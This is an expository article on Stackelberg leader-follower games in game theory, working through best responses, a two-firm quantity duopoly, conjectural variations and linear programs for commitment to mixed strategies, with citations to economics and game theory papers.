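# Stackelberg leadership: choosing an action by anticipating the other player's best response

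## Two-player games, best responses and the origin of the leader-follower model

Stackelberg leadership is a two-player model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The leader acts first, and the follower sees that action before choosing the response that suits it best. A leader who can predict this response can take it into account when choosing its own action. The model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described this behaviour in 1934 for a market with two sellers. Researchers later applied the model to supply chains, electricity grids and the defence of sites against attackers.

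### Payoffs and best responses

In a two-player game, player 1 chooses an action x from a set X, and player 2 chooses an action y from a set Y. Player 1 receives the payoff u1(x, y), and player 2 receives u2(x, y). Each payoff is a number that measures how much that player likes the outcome, and each player tries to make its own payoff as large as possible. The payoffs already include any goodwill or spite between the players, so neither player has any further interest in the other's payoff.

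A game in which each player has two actions can be written as a two-by-two table. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player its highest payoff against a given action of the other. Against Top, player 2's best response is Left, which pays 1 where Right pays 0. Against Bottom it is Right, for the same reason. The response function R collects these answers in one rule, here R(Top) = Left and R(Bottom) = Right. In general,

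R(x) = the set of all y in Y for which u2(x, y) ≥ u2(x, y′) for every y′ in Y.

R gives a set because two actions may be equally good. When there is only one best response, R(x) can simply denote that action.

Top is player 1's best response to anything player 2 does, because it gives a higher payoff than Bottom in both the left column (2 against 1) and the right column (4 against 3).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This table has exactly one, Top and Left, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 would do better at Bottom and Right, with a payoff of 3, and player 2 would do equally well, with a payoff of 1. But Bottom and Right is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could get 4 by switching to Top while player 2 plays Right.

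So far each player has picked a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and its payoff is the average under those probabilities. Suppose player 1 plays Bottom with probability p and Top otherwise. Player 2's average payoff is then 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so player 2's best response is Left when p is below one half and Right when p is above it. When p is exactly one half, the two are equally good, and the leader's expected payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie.

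### Choosing at the same time and choosing in turn

The Nash equilibrium of the table is the predicted outcome when the players choose simultaneously. Two firms choose simultaneously if neither learns the other's production plan before settling its own, even if they settle their plans weeks apart.

If player 2 sees player 1's action before choosing, the game is different even with the same payoffs, because player 2's strategy is now a plan with one action for each action player 1 might take, rather than a single action. When each player has two actions, player 2 has four possible plans: always Left, always Right, Left after Top and Right after Bottom, or the reverse.

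Backward induction solves such a game from its end. It first finds the last mover's best action in every situation that player could face, then finds the earlier mover's best action given those responses. In the table, player 2 answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right. Player 1 therefore gets 2 from Top and 3 from Bottom, and chooses Bottom. The order of moves has changed the outcome, although the payoffs are the same.

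The sequential game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which player 2 plans to play Left whatever player 1 does, and player 1 plays Top. Given this plan, player 1 gets 2 from Top and only 1 from Bottom, so it has no reason to switch. Player 2 has no reason to switch either, because Left gives it the best available payoff after Top, and Bottom never occurs. The equilibrium depends on player 2's threat to play Left after Bottom. If player 1 did play Bottom, however, player 2 would get 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it would do better not to carry out the threat.

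Subgame perfection rules out such threats. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves, treated as its own game. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. "Always Left" fails this condition in the subgame after Bottom. This leaves the solution found by backward induction, in which player 1 chooses Bottom and player 2 plays its best response to each action.

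### The leader's problem

In the Stackelberg model, player 1 is the leader and player 2 the follower. The leader must commit to its choice, meaning that it cannot revise the choice after the follower has responded. Without commitment, the leader in the table would want to switch from Bottom to Top once the follower had played Right, because it would then get 4. A follower who expected that switch would play Left, and the leader would lose its advantage. The definition assumes that a player can bind itself in this way but does not specify how.

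The leader then solves this problem:

maximise u1(x, y) over all pairs (x, y) in which y belongs to R(x).

The solution is the Stackelberg point, the best outcome for the leader among those in which the follower best-responds. When each leader action x has a single best response R(x), the leader maximises u1(x, R(x)) over x alone. In a Nash equilibrium, x and y must be best responses to each other. The leader's problem requires only that y be a best response to x, so Bottom can be the right commitment even though it is never a best response.

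The follower plays a best response in only two pairs of pure strategies in the table: Top with Left, and Bottom with Right. In *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, Cruz (1975) calls the set of these pairs the follower's reaction set. The leader would most prefer Top with Right but cannot bring it about, because the follower responds to Top with Left.

Cruz also points out that the leader must know the follower's payoffs to predict the follower's response, whereas the follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs. Once the follower knows what the leader has chosen, it only has to maximise its own payoff given that choice.

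Any game with simultaneous choice becomes a game of this kind if one player can commit first and the payoffs stay the same. Von Stengel and Zamir call the result a leadership game in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, a case they had studied in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004). In that case, the follower learns the probabilities but not which action the draw will produce. If the leader in the table commits to Bottom with probability 0.6, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader's average payoff is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4, which is more than the leader gets by committing to either pure strategy.

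### How the model came about

The response function is about a century older than game theory. Augustin Cournot (1838, reprinted in English in 2008), in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two proprietors who each own a spring and sell water of identical quality in the same market at no cost. The price depends on the total amount sold, D = D1 + D2, through some function f(D). The first proprietor therefore earns D1 × f(D), and Cournot has it choose D1 by the condition

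f(D) + D1 × f′(D) = 0.

The first term is the price that one more unit sells for. The second, which is negative because f falls as D rises, is the loss on the units already being sold. The second proprietor's condition is the same, with D2 in place of D1. Each condition defines a curve of best responses, and Cournot's equilibrium is the point where the two curves cross. Cournot found this point, now called a Nash equilibrium, more than a hundred years before John Nash gave the general definition.

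Cournot justified the crossing point by describing how the proprietors would adjust toward it. If one starts from some other output, the second responds to it, the first responds to that, and the steps shrink until both reach the crossing. At every step, each takes the other's output as fixed and chooses the most profitable response, without considering that this choice will change the other's output. Cournot saw that the two would earn more if they restricted output together, but thought this arrangement could last only "by means of a formal engagement", because each could gain for a while by departing from it.

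In *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, von Stackelberg (1934, in English 2011) wrote that economists had workable theories of markets with very many sellers and of markets with one, but still disagreed about the forms in between. In his account, a seller can take a dependent position, treating the other's output as given, as both of Cournot's proprietors do. Or it can take an independent position, knowing that the other behaves this way and setting its own output accordingly. With one seller in each position, the interlocking problem becomes a simple maximisation for the independent seller. The German verb for what the dependent seller does is *sich richten*, to orientate oneself, which the economist Wassily Leontief translated as "to follow" in his 1936 review of the book.

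The book did not present this as the normal outcome of a market with two sellers. The theory does not determine which position each seller takes, and von Stackelberg thought such markets had no equilibrium of their own. His last chapter treats safeguarding equilibrium as a function of economic policy and includes a section on the corporative markets of fascism. Economists kept the case with one leader and one follower. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, remarked in a comment on the English edition that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. The claim fits the one-leader case well, since the follower responds optimally to every output the leader could have chosen, not only to the one it does choose.

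Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, compared the theory with modern game theory and concluded that in a dynamic game the Nash equilibrium of Cournot's model will emerge. If so, a firm can remain the leader only if something besides its own wish to lead keeps it there, such as an order of moves that neither firm can change.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, by using two auxiliary games that differ in the order of moves. The lecture slides *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies* describe both games. In the minorant game, player 1 chooses a mixed strategy first, and player 2 then chooses knowing that strategy but not the action it will produce. In the majorant game the order is reversed, so player 1 chooses knowing player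 2's mixed strategy.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins differ and loses one if they match. If player 1 has to name a side and player 2 hears it before choosing, player 1 always loses. If player 1 can commit to a fair coin toss instead, it breaks even on average, and player 2 gains nothing from knowing about the toss. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a player can secure the same expected payoff moving first or second, as long as players can randomize. The auxiliary games made one player's knowledge of the other's choice an explicit part of the model, but players in zero-sum games still had no reason to want to lead.

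That reason appears once the players' interests overlap, and Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made it famous. Schelling argued that a player can gain by visibly giving up some of its own freedom. In the table above, Top is player 1's better action whatever player 2 does, yet removing it raises player 1's payoff from 2 to 3, because player 2 can then count on Bottom. Von Stackelberg had described how a seller in the independent position calculates, while Schelling asked what allows a player's choice to be believed and treated commitment as a move that the player has to make. He extended the idea to threats and promises, which bind a player to a way of responding rather than to one fixed action.

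In 1973, the control theorists M. Simaan and J. B. Cruz gave the leader-follower solution a general mathematical treatment. They extended it from markets to any two-player game, whether or not the players' interests are opposed, and derived conditions under which it exists. They also applied it to games that unfold over time, where each player controls part of a changing system. Cruz's survey two years later gives a natural example, in which a government chooses a policy by anticipating how the private sector, taking that policy as given, will best respond. When a game has several periods, a leader who recalculates halfway through may find that its original plan is no longer the best one for the periods that remain.

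### A market with two firms

A simple version of Cournot's market has room for most of the theory. Two firms sell the same good and have no costs. Firm 1 produces q1 units and firm 2 produces q2, each amount between 0 and 12, and fractions are allowed. The price is 12 − q1 − q2, or zero if that number is negative. Each firm's payoff is its profit:

u1(q1, q2) = q1 × price and u2(q1, q2) = q2 × price.

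Firm 1 leads. It fixes q1, firm 2 sees the figure, and then firm 2 chooses q2.

If the firms produce 3 and 5 units, the price is 4 and they earn 12 and 20. Firm 1 can earn more by making 4 units, because firm 2's best response is then to cut back to 4. Firm 2 would earn 15 if it stayed at 5 units, but 16 at 4 units. With both firms at 4 units, the price is again 4 and firm 1 also earns 16. Firm 1 would miss this gain if it assumed that firm 2 would stay at 5, because the price would then fall to 3 and firm 1 would still earn 12.

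## How the follower's response limits what the leader can reach

Firm 2's cut from 5 units to 4 is one value of its response function. To find the others, hold firm 1's output at q1 and look at firm 2's profit, q2 × (12 − q1 − q2). This is zero when firm 2 makes nothing, and zero again when it makes 12 − q1 units, because the price has then fallen to zero. In between, the profit follows a parabola that peaks halfway:

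R(q1) = (12 − q1)/2.

Calculus gives the same answer. As firm 2 expands, its profit changes at the rate 12 − q1 − 2q2, which is positive below this output and negative above it. Firm 2 therefore makes half a unit less for every unit that firm 1 adds. (At q1 = 12 the price is zero whatever firm 2 does, so every output is a best response. Firm 1 earns nothing there, so the case doesn't affect its choice.)

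### The leader's feasible set

A pair of outputs (q1, q2) is a point in a square with sides of length 12. If firm 1 could choose both outputs, it would pick (6, 0) and earn 36. But it controls only q1, and firm 2 chooses q2 in response, so firm 1 can reach only the points on the graph of R, which here is a straight line from (0, 6) to (12, 0).

In *Stackelberg-solvable games and pre-play communication*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1980) require each follower, when there are several, to best-respond to both the leader and the other followers. The followers therefore play a Nash equilibrium among themselves after the leader acts.

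Some points on firm 2's line are:

| Firm 1's output | Firm 2's response | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, firm 1 must also be on its own response curve, q1 = (12 − q2)/2. The two curves cross only at (4, 4), where each firm earns 16.

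A leader needs only firm 2's line. Substituting R(q1) for q2 gives firm 1's profit as a function of its own output alone:

u1(q1, R(q1)) = q1 × (12 − q1 − (12 − q1)/2) = q1 × (12 − q1)/2.

The leader's profit, q1 × (12 − q1)/2, peaks at q1 = 6. Firm 2 responds by producing 3, so the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 and Firm 2 earns 9. A monopolist would earn q1 × (12 − q1), twice the leader's profit at every output, so the leader produces the same 6 units as a monopolist but sells them at half the price. The match between the two outputs depends on the straight-line demand and the equal costs.

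Both firms earn less because firm 1 can only choose points on firm 2's response line. At (4, 2) the price would be 6 and the profits 24 and 12, compared with 18 and 9 at (6, 3). Firm 1 can't reach (4, 2) by making 4 units, because firm 2 would respond with 4 and earn 16 instead of 12. Firm 1 would also earn 16, less than it gets at (6, 3). To reach (4, 2), it would have to announce a rule that makes its own output depend on firm 2's.

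The leader's payoffs do not affect the line, only which point on it the leader prefers. If firm 1 had to pay 2 for each unit it made, firm 2's line would stay where it is and firm 1 would move along it to (4, 4). If firm 2 had to pay the 2 instead, the line would drop to R(q1) = (10 − q1)/2, and firm 1 would choose 7 units, leaving firm 2 to make 1.5.

### The first-order condition

In a general game with smooth payoffs and a single best response to each x, the leader maximises u1(x, R(x)). A small increase in x affects this payoff directly, and also indirectly by changing the follower's action. At an optimum inside the leader's range, the two effects cancel:

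∂u1/∂x + R′(x) × ∂u1/∂y = 0, evaluated at y = R(x).

In the duopoly, the direct effect is 12 − 2q1 − q2. The indirect effect is −½ × (−q1) = q1/2, because firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for each unit firm 1 adds, and each unit firm 2 cuts raises firm 1's profit by q1. At (4, 4) the direct effect is zero, so firm 1 has no reason to change its output in the simultaneous game. The indirect effect there is 2, so a leader still gains by expanding. At (6, 3) the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +3, so they cancel.

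The slope R′(x) comes from the follower's own condition. If R(x) is inside the follower's range, then ∂u2/∂y = 0 at (x, R(x)). This holds for every x nearby, so the left side must stay at zero as x changes. Differentiating it with respect to x gives

∂²u2/∂x∂y + R′(x) × ∂²u2/∂y² = 0, and therefore R′(x) = −(∂²u2/∂x∂y) / (∂²u2/∂y²).

The formula requires a negative denominator, which holds when the follower's payoff curves downward at its peak. R′ then has the same sign as ∂²u2/∂x∂y, which measures how a higher x changes the follower's gain from raising y slightly. In the duopoly, one more unit from firm 1 lowers the price firm 2 gets for an extra unit by 1, so this derivative is −1. The denominator is −2, so the slope is −½.

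The first-order condition can fail where the response function has a kink. Suppose firm 2 pays 5 per unit and firm 1 still pays nothing. Firm 2's response is then (7 − q1)/2 until firm 1 makes 7 units, and zero after that. Firm 1 earns 33 if it makes 6 units and 35 if it makes 7, which is just enough to keep firm 2 out. Beyond 7, firm 1 has the market to itself, and making more only lowers its profit. Its best choice is therefore at the kink, where R has no single slope. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet likewise find, in their version of the duopoly with costs, that a leader with a large enough cost advantage leaves the follower producing nothing.

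### The tangency picture

Economists often draw all this with q1 on the horizontal axis and q2 on the vertical one. An isoprofit curve joins the points that give a firm the same profit. For firm 1 and a profit of k, its equation is

q2 = 12 − q1 − k/q1.

Each of these curves peaks at q1 = √k. Lower curves mean higher profits for firm 1, which gains whenever firm 2 produces less. As the leader, firm 1 wants the lowest curve that still meets firm 2's best-response line.

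The hill-shaped curve of output pairs that give the leader a profit of 16 crosses the follower's best-response line at (4, 4) and (8, 2). Between those crossings, the line runs below the curve, where the leader earns more than 16. The curve for 18 touches the line only at (6, 3), where both have a slope of −½, so 18 is the most the leader can earn. The curve for 20 lies entirely below the line, so no output gives the leader that much. The point (4, 2) would give the leader 24, but it is well below the line and can't be reached.

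Tangency is equivalent to the first-order condition above. Setting the slope of an isoprofit curve, −(∂u1/∂x)/(∂u1/∂y), equal to R′(x) and rearranging gives that condition.

The picture also shows why the leader ends up off its own response curve. That curve runs through the peaks of the hills, because a firm that best-responds cannot gain from a small change in its own output. Firm 2's line slopes down, so it can touch a hill only on the downward side, to the right of the peak. The leader therefore produces more than its best response to the follower's output. Against 3 units, firm 1's best response is 4.5, which would earn it 20.25 instead of 18, so a leader that could revise its output afterwards would be tempted to cut it. More generally, the leader can be on its own response curve only if R′(x) is zero or if a small change in the follower's action does not affect the leader's payoff.

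### Other beliefs about the slope

The leader's condition contains the true slope of the follower's response. An older approach instead uses the slope the firm believes in, which is the change it expects in the other's output for each unit it adds to its own. Economists call this a conjectural variation, or conjecture. The idea goes back to the English statistician Arthur Bowley, who wrote down the first-order conditions of two producers in 1924. In a passage quoted in Hollway's *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*, Bowley observed that solving them requires knowing one output as a function of the other, which "depends on what each producer thinks the other is likely to do".

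Write v1 for firm 1's conjecture. Firm 1 expects each extra unit to lower the price by 1 + v1, so it expands until the price equals (1 + v1) × q1. This gives

q1 = (12 − q2)/(2 + v1),

and firm 2's condition is the same with the labels exchanged. Julien, Musy and Saidi (2014), in *Exploring Duopoly Markets with Conjectural Variations*, solve the two conditions together for a market with straight-line demand. In this duopoly their solution becomes

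q1 = 12 × (1 + v2) / ((2 + v1)(2 + v2) − 1),

again with the labels exchanged for q2. Different pairs of beliefs produce most of the standard market models:

| v1 | v2 | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| −½ | 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| −½ | −½ | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| −1 | −1 | any split of 12 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

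When both beliefs are zero, each firm takes the other's output as given, as in the simultaneous model. When firm 1's belief is −½ and firm 2's is zero, the result is the leader model, because −½ is the true slope of firm 2's response. If each firm expects the other to match its increases, the two share the monopoly output. If each expects the other to offset its increases exactly, each believes its own output doesn't affect the price, and both expand output until the price is zero.

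The match with the leader model doesn't depend on linear demand. Julien, Musy and Saidi (2011) show in *The Stackelberg equilibrium as a consistent conjectural equilibrium* that, with general demand and cost functions and several leaders and followers, leaders in a simultaneous game who have correct beliefs about the slope of the followers' response face the same first-order conditions as leaders who move first. Holding these beliefs can therefore lead to the same outputs as moving first, although followers have an output to respond to only when the leaders move first.

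### What consistent conjectures require

If firms can hold any belief about how their rival will respond, the model can fit almost any pair of outputs, so it predicts little unless those beliefs are restricted. In 1981 the economist Timothy Bresnahan proposed that each firm's conjecture should equal the actual slope of the other's response at the equilibrium. Leontief had sketched this possibility in his 1936 review of von Stackelberg's book, with two sellers who both act as leaders and both find their expectations confirmed.

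The complication is that a firm's response depends on its own conjecture. If firm 2 believes in v2, its response curve is q2 = (12 − q1)/(2 + v2), with a slope of −1/(2 + v2). Consistency therefore requires

v1 = −1/(2 + v2) and v2 = −1/(2 + v1).

Multiplying out both equations gives v1 = v2, and then (v1 + 1)² = 0, so the only consistent belief is −1. In *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*, Holt (1982) derives the same result, a price of zero and no profits, for any straight-line demand without costs.

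More accurate beliefs ruin both firms because each correction makes them more willing to expand. Suppose both start with a conjecture of zero. Each firm's actual response then has a slope of −½, so both correct their conjectures to −½. Each now expects the other to cut output when it expands, so both produce more aggressively, and their responses have a slope of −⅔. Further corrections give −¾, then −⅘, and so on toward −1, as each firm expects the other to cut output by a bit more.

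The leader model avoids this because only one firm anticipates a response. Firm 1's belief of −½ is correct because firm 2 takes q1 as given, and firm 2 is right to do so because firm 1 has already fixed q1. If the two chose simultaneously with these beliefs, firm 1's response curve would have a slope of −⅔, so firm 2's belief of zero would fail the consistency test. Laitner (1980) similarly concluded that in static duopoly generally, if one firm accurately predicts its rival's reactions, those reactions can't come from rational calculation.

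Outside simple cases, a consistent pair of beliefs may not exist. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (2023) shows that even quadratic payoffs do not guarantee one. Researchers still use conjectures, but some treat consistency as optional. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025) treats conjectures as something to design, and can add the condition that they match the slopes of the players' best responses.

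### Why a one-shot game has no reactions

The main objection to conjectural variations is that firms that choose once and simultaneously cannot react to each other. Suppose both firms plan to make 4 units and firm 1 switches to 5. Firm 2 doesn't see the switch, so it still makes 4. The slope of firm 2's response curve describes only what firm 2 would have chosen if it had expected a different output from firm 1. Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, concludes that expecting no reaction is the only belief that supports an equilibrium in which neither player is mistaken.

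On this view, Bresnahan's test is flawed because it compares firms' conjectures with the slopes of their response curves. Both firms can hold a conjecture of −1 that matches those slopes and still be wrong about what would happen if one of them deviated. If they split the 12 units equally, firm 1 could cut its output from 6 to 3, raise the price to 3 and earn 9 instead of nothing. It stays at 6 only because it expects firm 2 to make up the difference, but firm 2 cannot react in a simultaneous game. Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, argued that such conjectures rely on a "deus ex machina" that does not itself optimise, which makes them unsuitable for explaining competition between firms that do.

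The usual reply is that a conjecture stands in for something the static model leaves out. Julien and colleagues mention that it can summarise a repeated game, where firms do respond to each other over time, though they defend it mainly as a teaching device that covers many market structures with one calculation. That seems reasonable, but the explanation then comes from the repeated game, and the conjecture has to be derived by analysing that game.

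A more precise reply is to change what the firms choose. In *Competition in supply functions and conjectural variations* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2023), each firm chooses a supply function, a rule that says how much it will sell at each price. If firm 2 commits to selling α + βp units at price p, then an expansion by firm 1 lowers the price, and firm 2's rule reduces its sales. With this duopoly's demand, firm 2 sells β/(1 + β) units less for each unit that firm 1 adds. When β is zero, firm 1 expects no reaction, as in the simultaneous model, and when β is 1, it expects a reaction of −½. Firm 1's belief is correct, and the outcome is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but of a different game, in which firms choose rules instead of quantities and the slope of the rules is part of the game's description. This doesn't show that a firm choosing a fixed quantity should expect any reaction.

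Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, defend consistency without claiming that it is rational. They model a large population of firms that meet in random pairs, each with a fixed conjecture, and the more profitable conjectures spread. When marginal costs rise with output, the conjectures that survive are close to the consistent one. This result fails in a market without costs, like the one here. A firm with a conjecture of −1 expands until the price is zero, so it earns nothing against any rival, while firms with less extreme conjectures can profit when paired with one another.

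Holt also tested the idea in the laboratory. In an earlier price-setting experiment, the average price was 19.5, close to the consistent-conjectures prediction of 19.2 and above the Nash equilibria at 17 and 18. But that experiment wasn't designed to separate the theories, so Holt ran one in which their predictions were far apart. Pairs of students chose quantities in a market with a price of 12 − (q1 + q2)/2. Joint profit was highest at a total output of 12, the Nash equilibrium total was 16, and the consistent-conjectures total was 24. Holt added 45 cents to each student's payoff in every period, so students earned something even at the zero-profit outcome.

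Twelve pairs of students played for 13 periods, and 16 of the students then played 9 more with new partners. In the final periods, the mean and median of the pairs' combined output were between 14 and 16, and no pair produced more than 21. The students saw each other's choices after every period and could react in the next one, which favoured conjectures more than a one-shot game would have. The Nash equilibrium still predicted their behaviour better, although some pairs restricted output together.

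## Inverting the response function: choosing the follower's action first

In the duopoly, firm 1 predicted firm 2's response to each output firm 1 could choose, then picked the one that gave it the most profit. Firm 1 can also start by choosing the output it wants from firm 2, then work out what it would have to produce itself to get that response.

This requires the response function in reverse. The inverse response set of a follower action y contains all the leader actions to which y is a best response:

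R⁻¹(y) = the set of all x in X for which y belongs to R(x).

In the earlier game with Top and Bottom, R⁻¹(Left) contains only Top, and R⁻¹(Right) contains only Bottom. In other games, an inverse response set can contain many leader actions or none.

The leader then solves its problem in two steps:

1. For each follower action y, find the leader's best action within R⁻¹(y) and call the resulting payoff v(y). If the set is empty, skip y.
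2. Compare v(y) across the follower's actions and pick the highest.

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) defines the leader's optimum both ways and treats the two definitions as equivalent. They are equivalent because both methods search the same set of pairs, those in which the follower best-responds, with one method sorting them by the leader's action and the other by the follower's. Suppose the direct method finds the pair (x*, y*). Since y* is a best response to x*, the action x* belongs to R⁻¹(y*), so v(y*) is at least u1(x*, y*). Every v(y) also comes from a pair in which the follower best-responds, and the direct method has established that no such pair gives the leader a higher payoff than (x*, y*). The highest v(y) is therefore u1(x*, y*).

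### Inversion in the duopoly

Firm 2's response is q2 = (12 − q1)/2. Solving for q1 gives

q1 = 12 − 2 × q2,

which is the output firm 1 must produce to make q2 firm 2's best response. The price is then 12 − (12 − 2 × q2) − q2, which simplifies to q2, so firm 1's profit is

v(q2) = (12 − 2 × q2) × q2.

Firm 1's profit is zero when q2 is 0 or 6 and peaks halfway between, at q2 = 3. Firm 1 gets that response by producing 12 − 6 = 6 units, and earns 18, as before.

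The first-order condition is also equivalent to the direct one. The inverse function has slope 1/R′, so setting the slope of v to zero and multiplying by R′ gives the direct condition.

For this duopoly, inversion only replaces one parabola with another. The two methods differ when some follower actions are best responses to no leader action, or to many.

Firm 2 would make 6 units if it had the market to itself, and it makes less the more firm 1 produces. Outputs above 6 are therefore never its best response, except in the degenerate case q1 = 12. For q2 = 8, the formula still gives q1 = −4, which firm 1 cannot produce. Firm 1 would not want such a response anyway, but a state-owned leader that wanted to raise firm 2's output would need to know that the limit is 6.

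Many leader actions can share one response. If firm 1's range extended to 15 instead of 12, the price would be zero at every output from 12 up, and producing nothing would be a best response to each of those outputs. R would then have no inverse function at 0, because more than one q1 would lead to that response. The inverse response set would still exist, and step 1 is to pick the best action in it.

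This helps in the earlier variant in which firm 2 pays 5 per unit and the direct first-order condition fails at the kink. The inverse response set of q2 = 0 is the whole range from 7 to 12, and the best output in it is 7, which earns firm 1 35. For a positive q2, firm 1 must produce 7 − 2 × q2. The price is then 5 + q2, and the profit is

(7 − 2 × q2) × (5 + q2) = 35 − 3 × q2 − 2 × q2².

Firm 1's profit falls as q2 rises, so firm 1 does best by keeping firm 2 out. The kink is now an endpoint of the range of q2, where the derivative doesn't have to be zero at a maximum.

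### One linear program for each follower action

Inversion is most useful when both players have finitely many actions and the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. Suppose the leader has m actions and takes action i with probability p_i. The follower's expected payoff from action k is then the sum of the entries in column k of its payoff table, weighted by these probabilities. Action j is a best response if its expected payoff is at least as large as every other action's.

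Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the probabilities, so if j is a best response to two mixed strategies, it is also a best response to any weighted average of them. The inverse response set of j is therefore convex. With three leader actions, the mixed strategies form a triangle, and the inverse response sets divide it into polygons that normally meet only along their edges.

Within one region the follower's action stays the same, and the leader's payoff is also a weighted sum of the probabilities. Step 1 for a follower action j is therefore a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

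maximise Σi pi × u1(i, j)

subject to Σi pi × u2(i, j) ≥ Σi pi × u2(i, k) for every follower action k,

p1 + … + pm = 1, and every pi ≥ 0.

The leader solves one such program for each follower action and keeps the solution with the highest value. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in 2006, and von Stengel and Zamir also use it to analyze leadership in finite games.

The method considers only pure responses by the follower, which does not reduce the payoff the leader can achieve. A follower randomises only among best responses, and the leader's payoff from the mixture is an average of its payoffs from those actions, so at least one of them is as good for the leader as the mixture.

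A standard example, which Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) use in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, has these payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

This is the earlier game with Top and Bottom, but with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs. The leader therefore gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium and 2 by committing to D.

Let p be the probability that the leader plays D. The follower expects 1 − p from L and p from R. The program for L therefore maximises the leader's payoff, 1 − p, subject to p ≤ ½, which gives p = 0 and a value of 1. The program for R maximises 3 − p subject to p ≥ ½, which gives p = ½ and a value of 2.5. The leader should therefore induce R by playing each action with probability ½. This leaves the follower indifferent, so the solution depends on the follower choosing R. Conitzer and Korzhyk point out that a leader who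 plays D with probability 0.51 makes R strictly better for the follower and still gets 2.49.

The direct method would have to maximise a payoff that falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as p rises to one half, jumps to 2.5, and then falls to 2. Calculus is little help with such a function. With two leader actions, one can plot it and see the peak, but with fifty, the jumps lie along the boundaries of regions in a 49-dimensional space. Inversion splits the problem along those boundaries.

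### Responses that only a mixture can bring about

Now give the follower a third action, M, which pays it 0.6 whatever the leader does:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 4, 0.6 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 0.6 | 2, 1 |

M is not a best response to U or to D. But when the leader is unpredictable enough, the follower prefers the safe 0.6 to a gamble on L or R. The three programs give:

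| Follower's action | Probabilities of D that induce it | Leader's payoff | Best probability of D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 to 0.4 | 1 − p | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 − 2p | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| R | 0.6 to 1 | 3 − p | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The leader's best response to aim for is M, which it could never have obtained by committing to a single action.

If M paid the follower 0.4 instead, no commitment would induce the follower to play M, because L or R would pay at least 0.5 whatever the leader committed to. The program for M would have no solution. This is the finite counterpart of asking firm 2 for 8 units. Comparing M with L and R separately could miss this, since M beats L when the leader plays D and beats R when the leader plays U.

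### Committing to a dominated strategy

In the two-by-two game, U strictly dominates D because it gives the leader a payoff 1 higher in either column. Yet the leader's optimal strategy plays D with probability one half. A committed leader has to compare U followed by L with D followed by R, because the follower responds to the commitment. The usual argument against playing a dominated strategy holds the follower's action fixed, which is right only when the players choose simultaneously.

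The leader plays D only to induce the response R. Each percentage point of probability it moves from U to D lowers its payoff by 0.01, whatever the follower does, while the follower's switch from L to R raises it by 2. The leader must move at least half the probability to induce that switch, so it loses 0.5, gains 2, and goes from 1 to 2.5. Pure commitment to D induces the same response, but the leader loses 1 instead of 0.5.

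(The leader in the duopoly doesn't do anything quite so odd. Its 6 units are too many against firm 2's 3, but they would be the best response if firm 2 made nothing, so no other output dominates them.)

Inspections work in a similar way. In lecture notes titled *Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games*, Kroer (2022) gives an example in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and another player decides whether to cheat:

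| | Cheat | Don't cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| **Don't inspect** | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

An inspection costs the inspector 1, and cheating by the other player hurts the inspector badly, whether or not the inspector catches it. If the players choose simultaneously, the inspector inspects with probability 1/10, the other player cheats with probability 1/5, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2.

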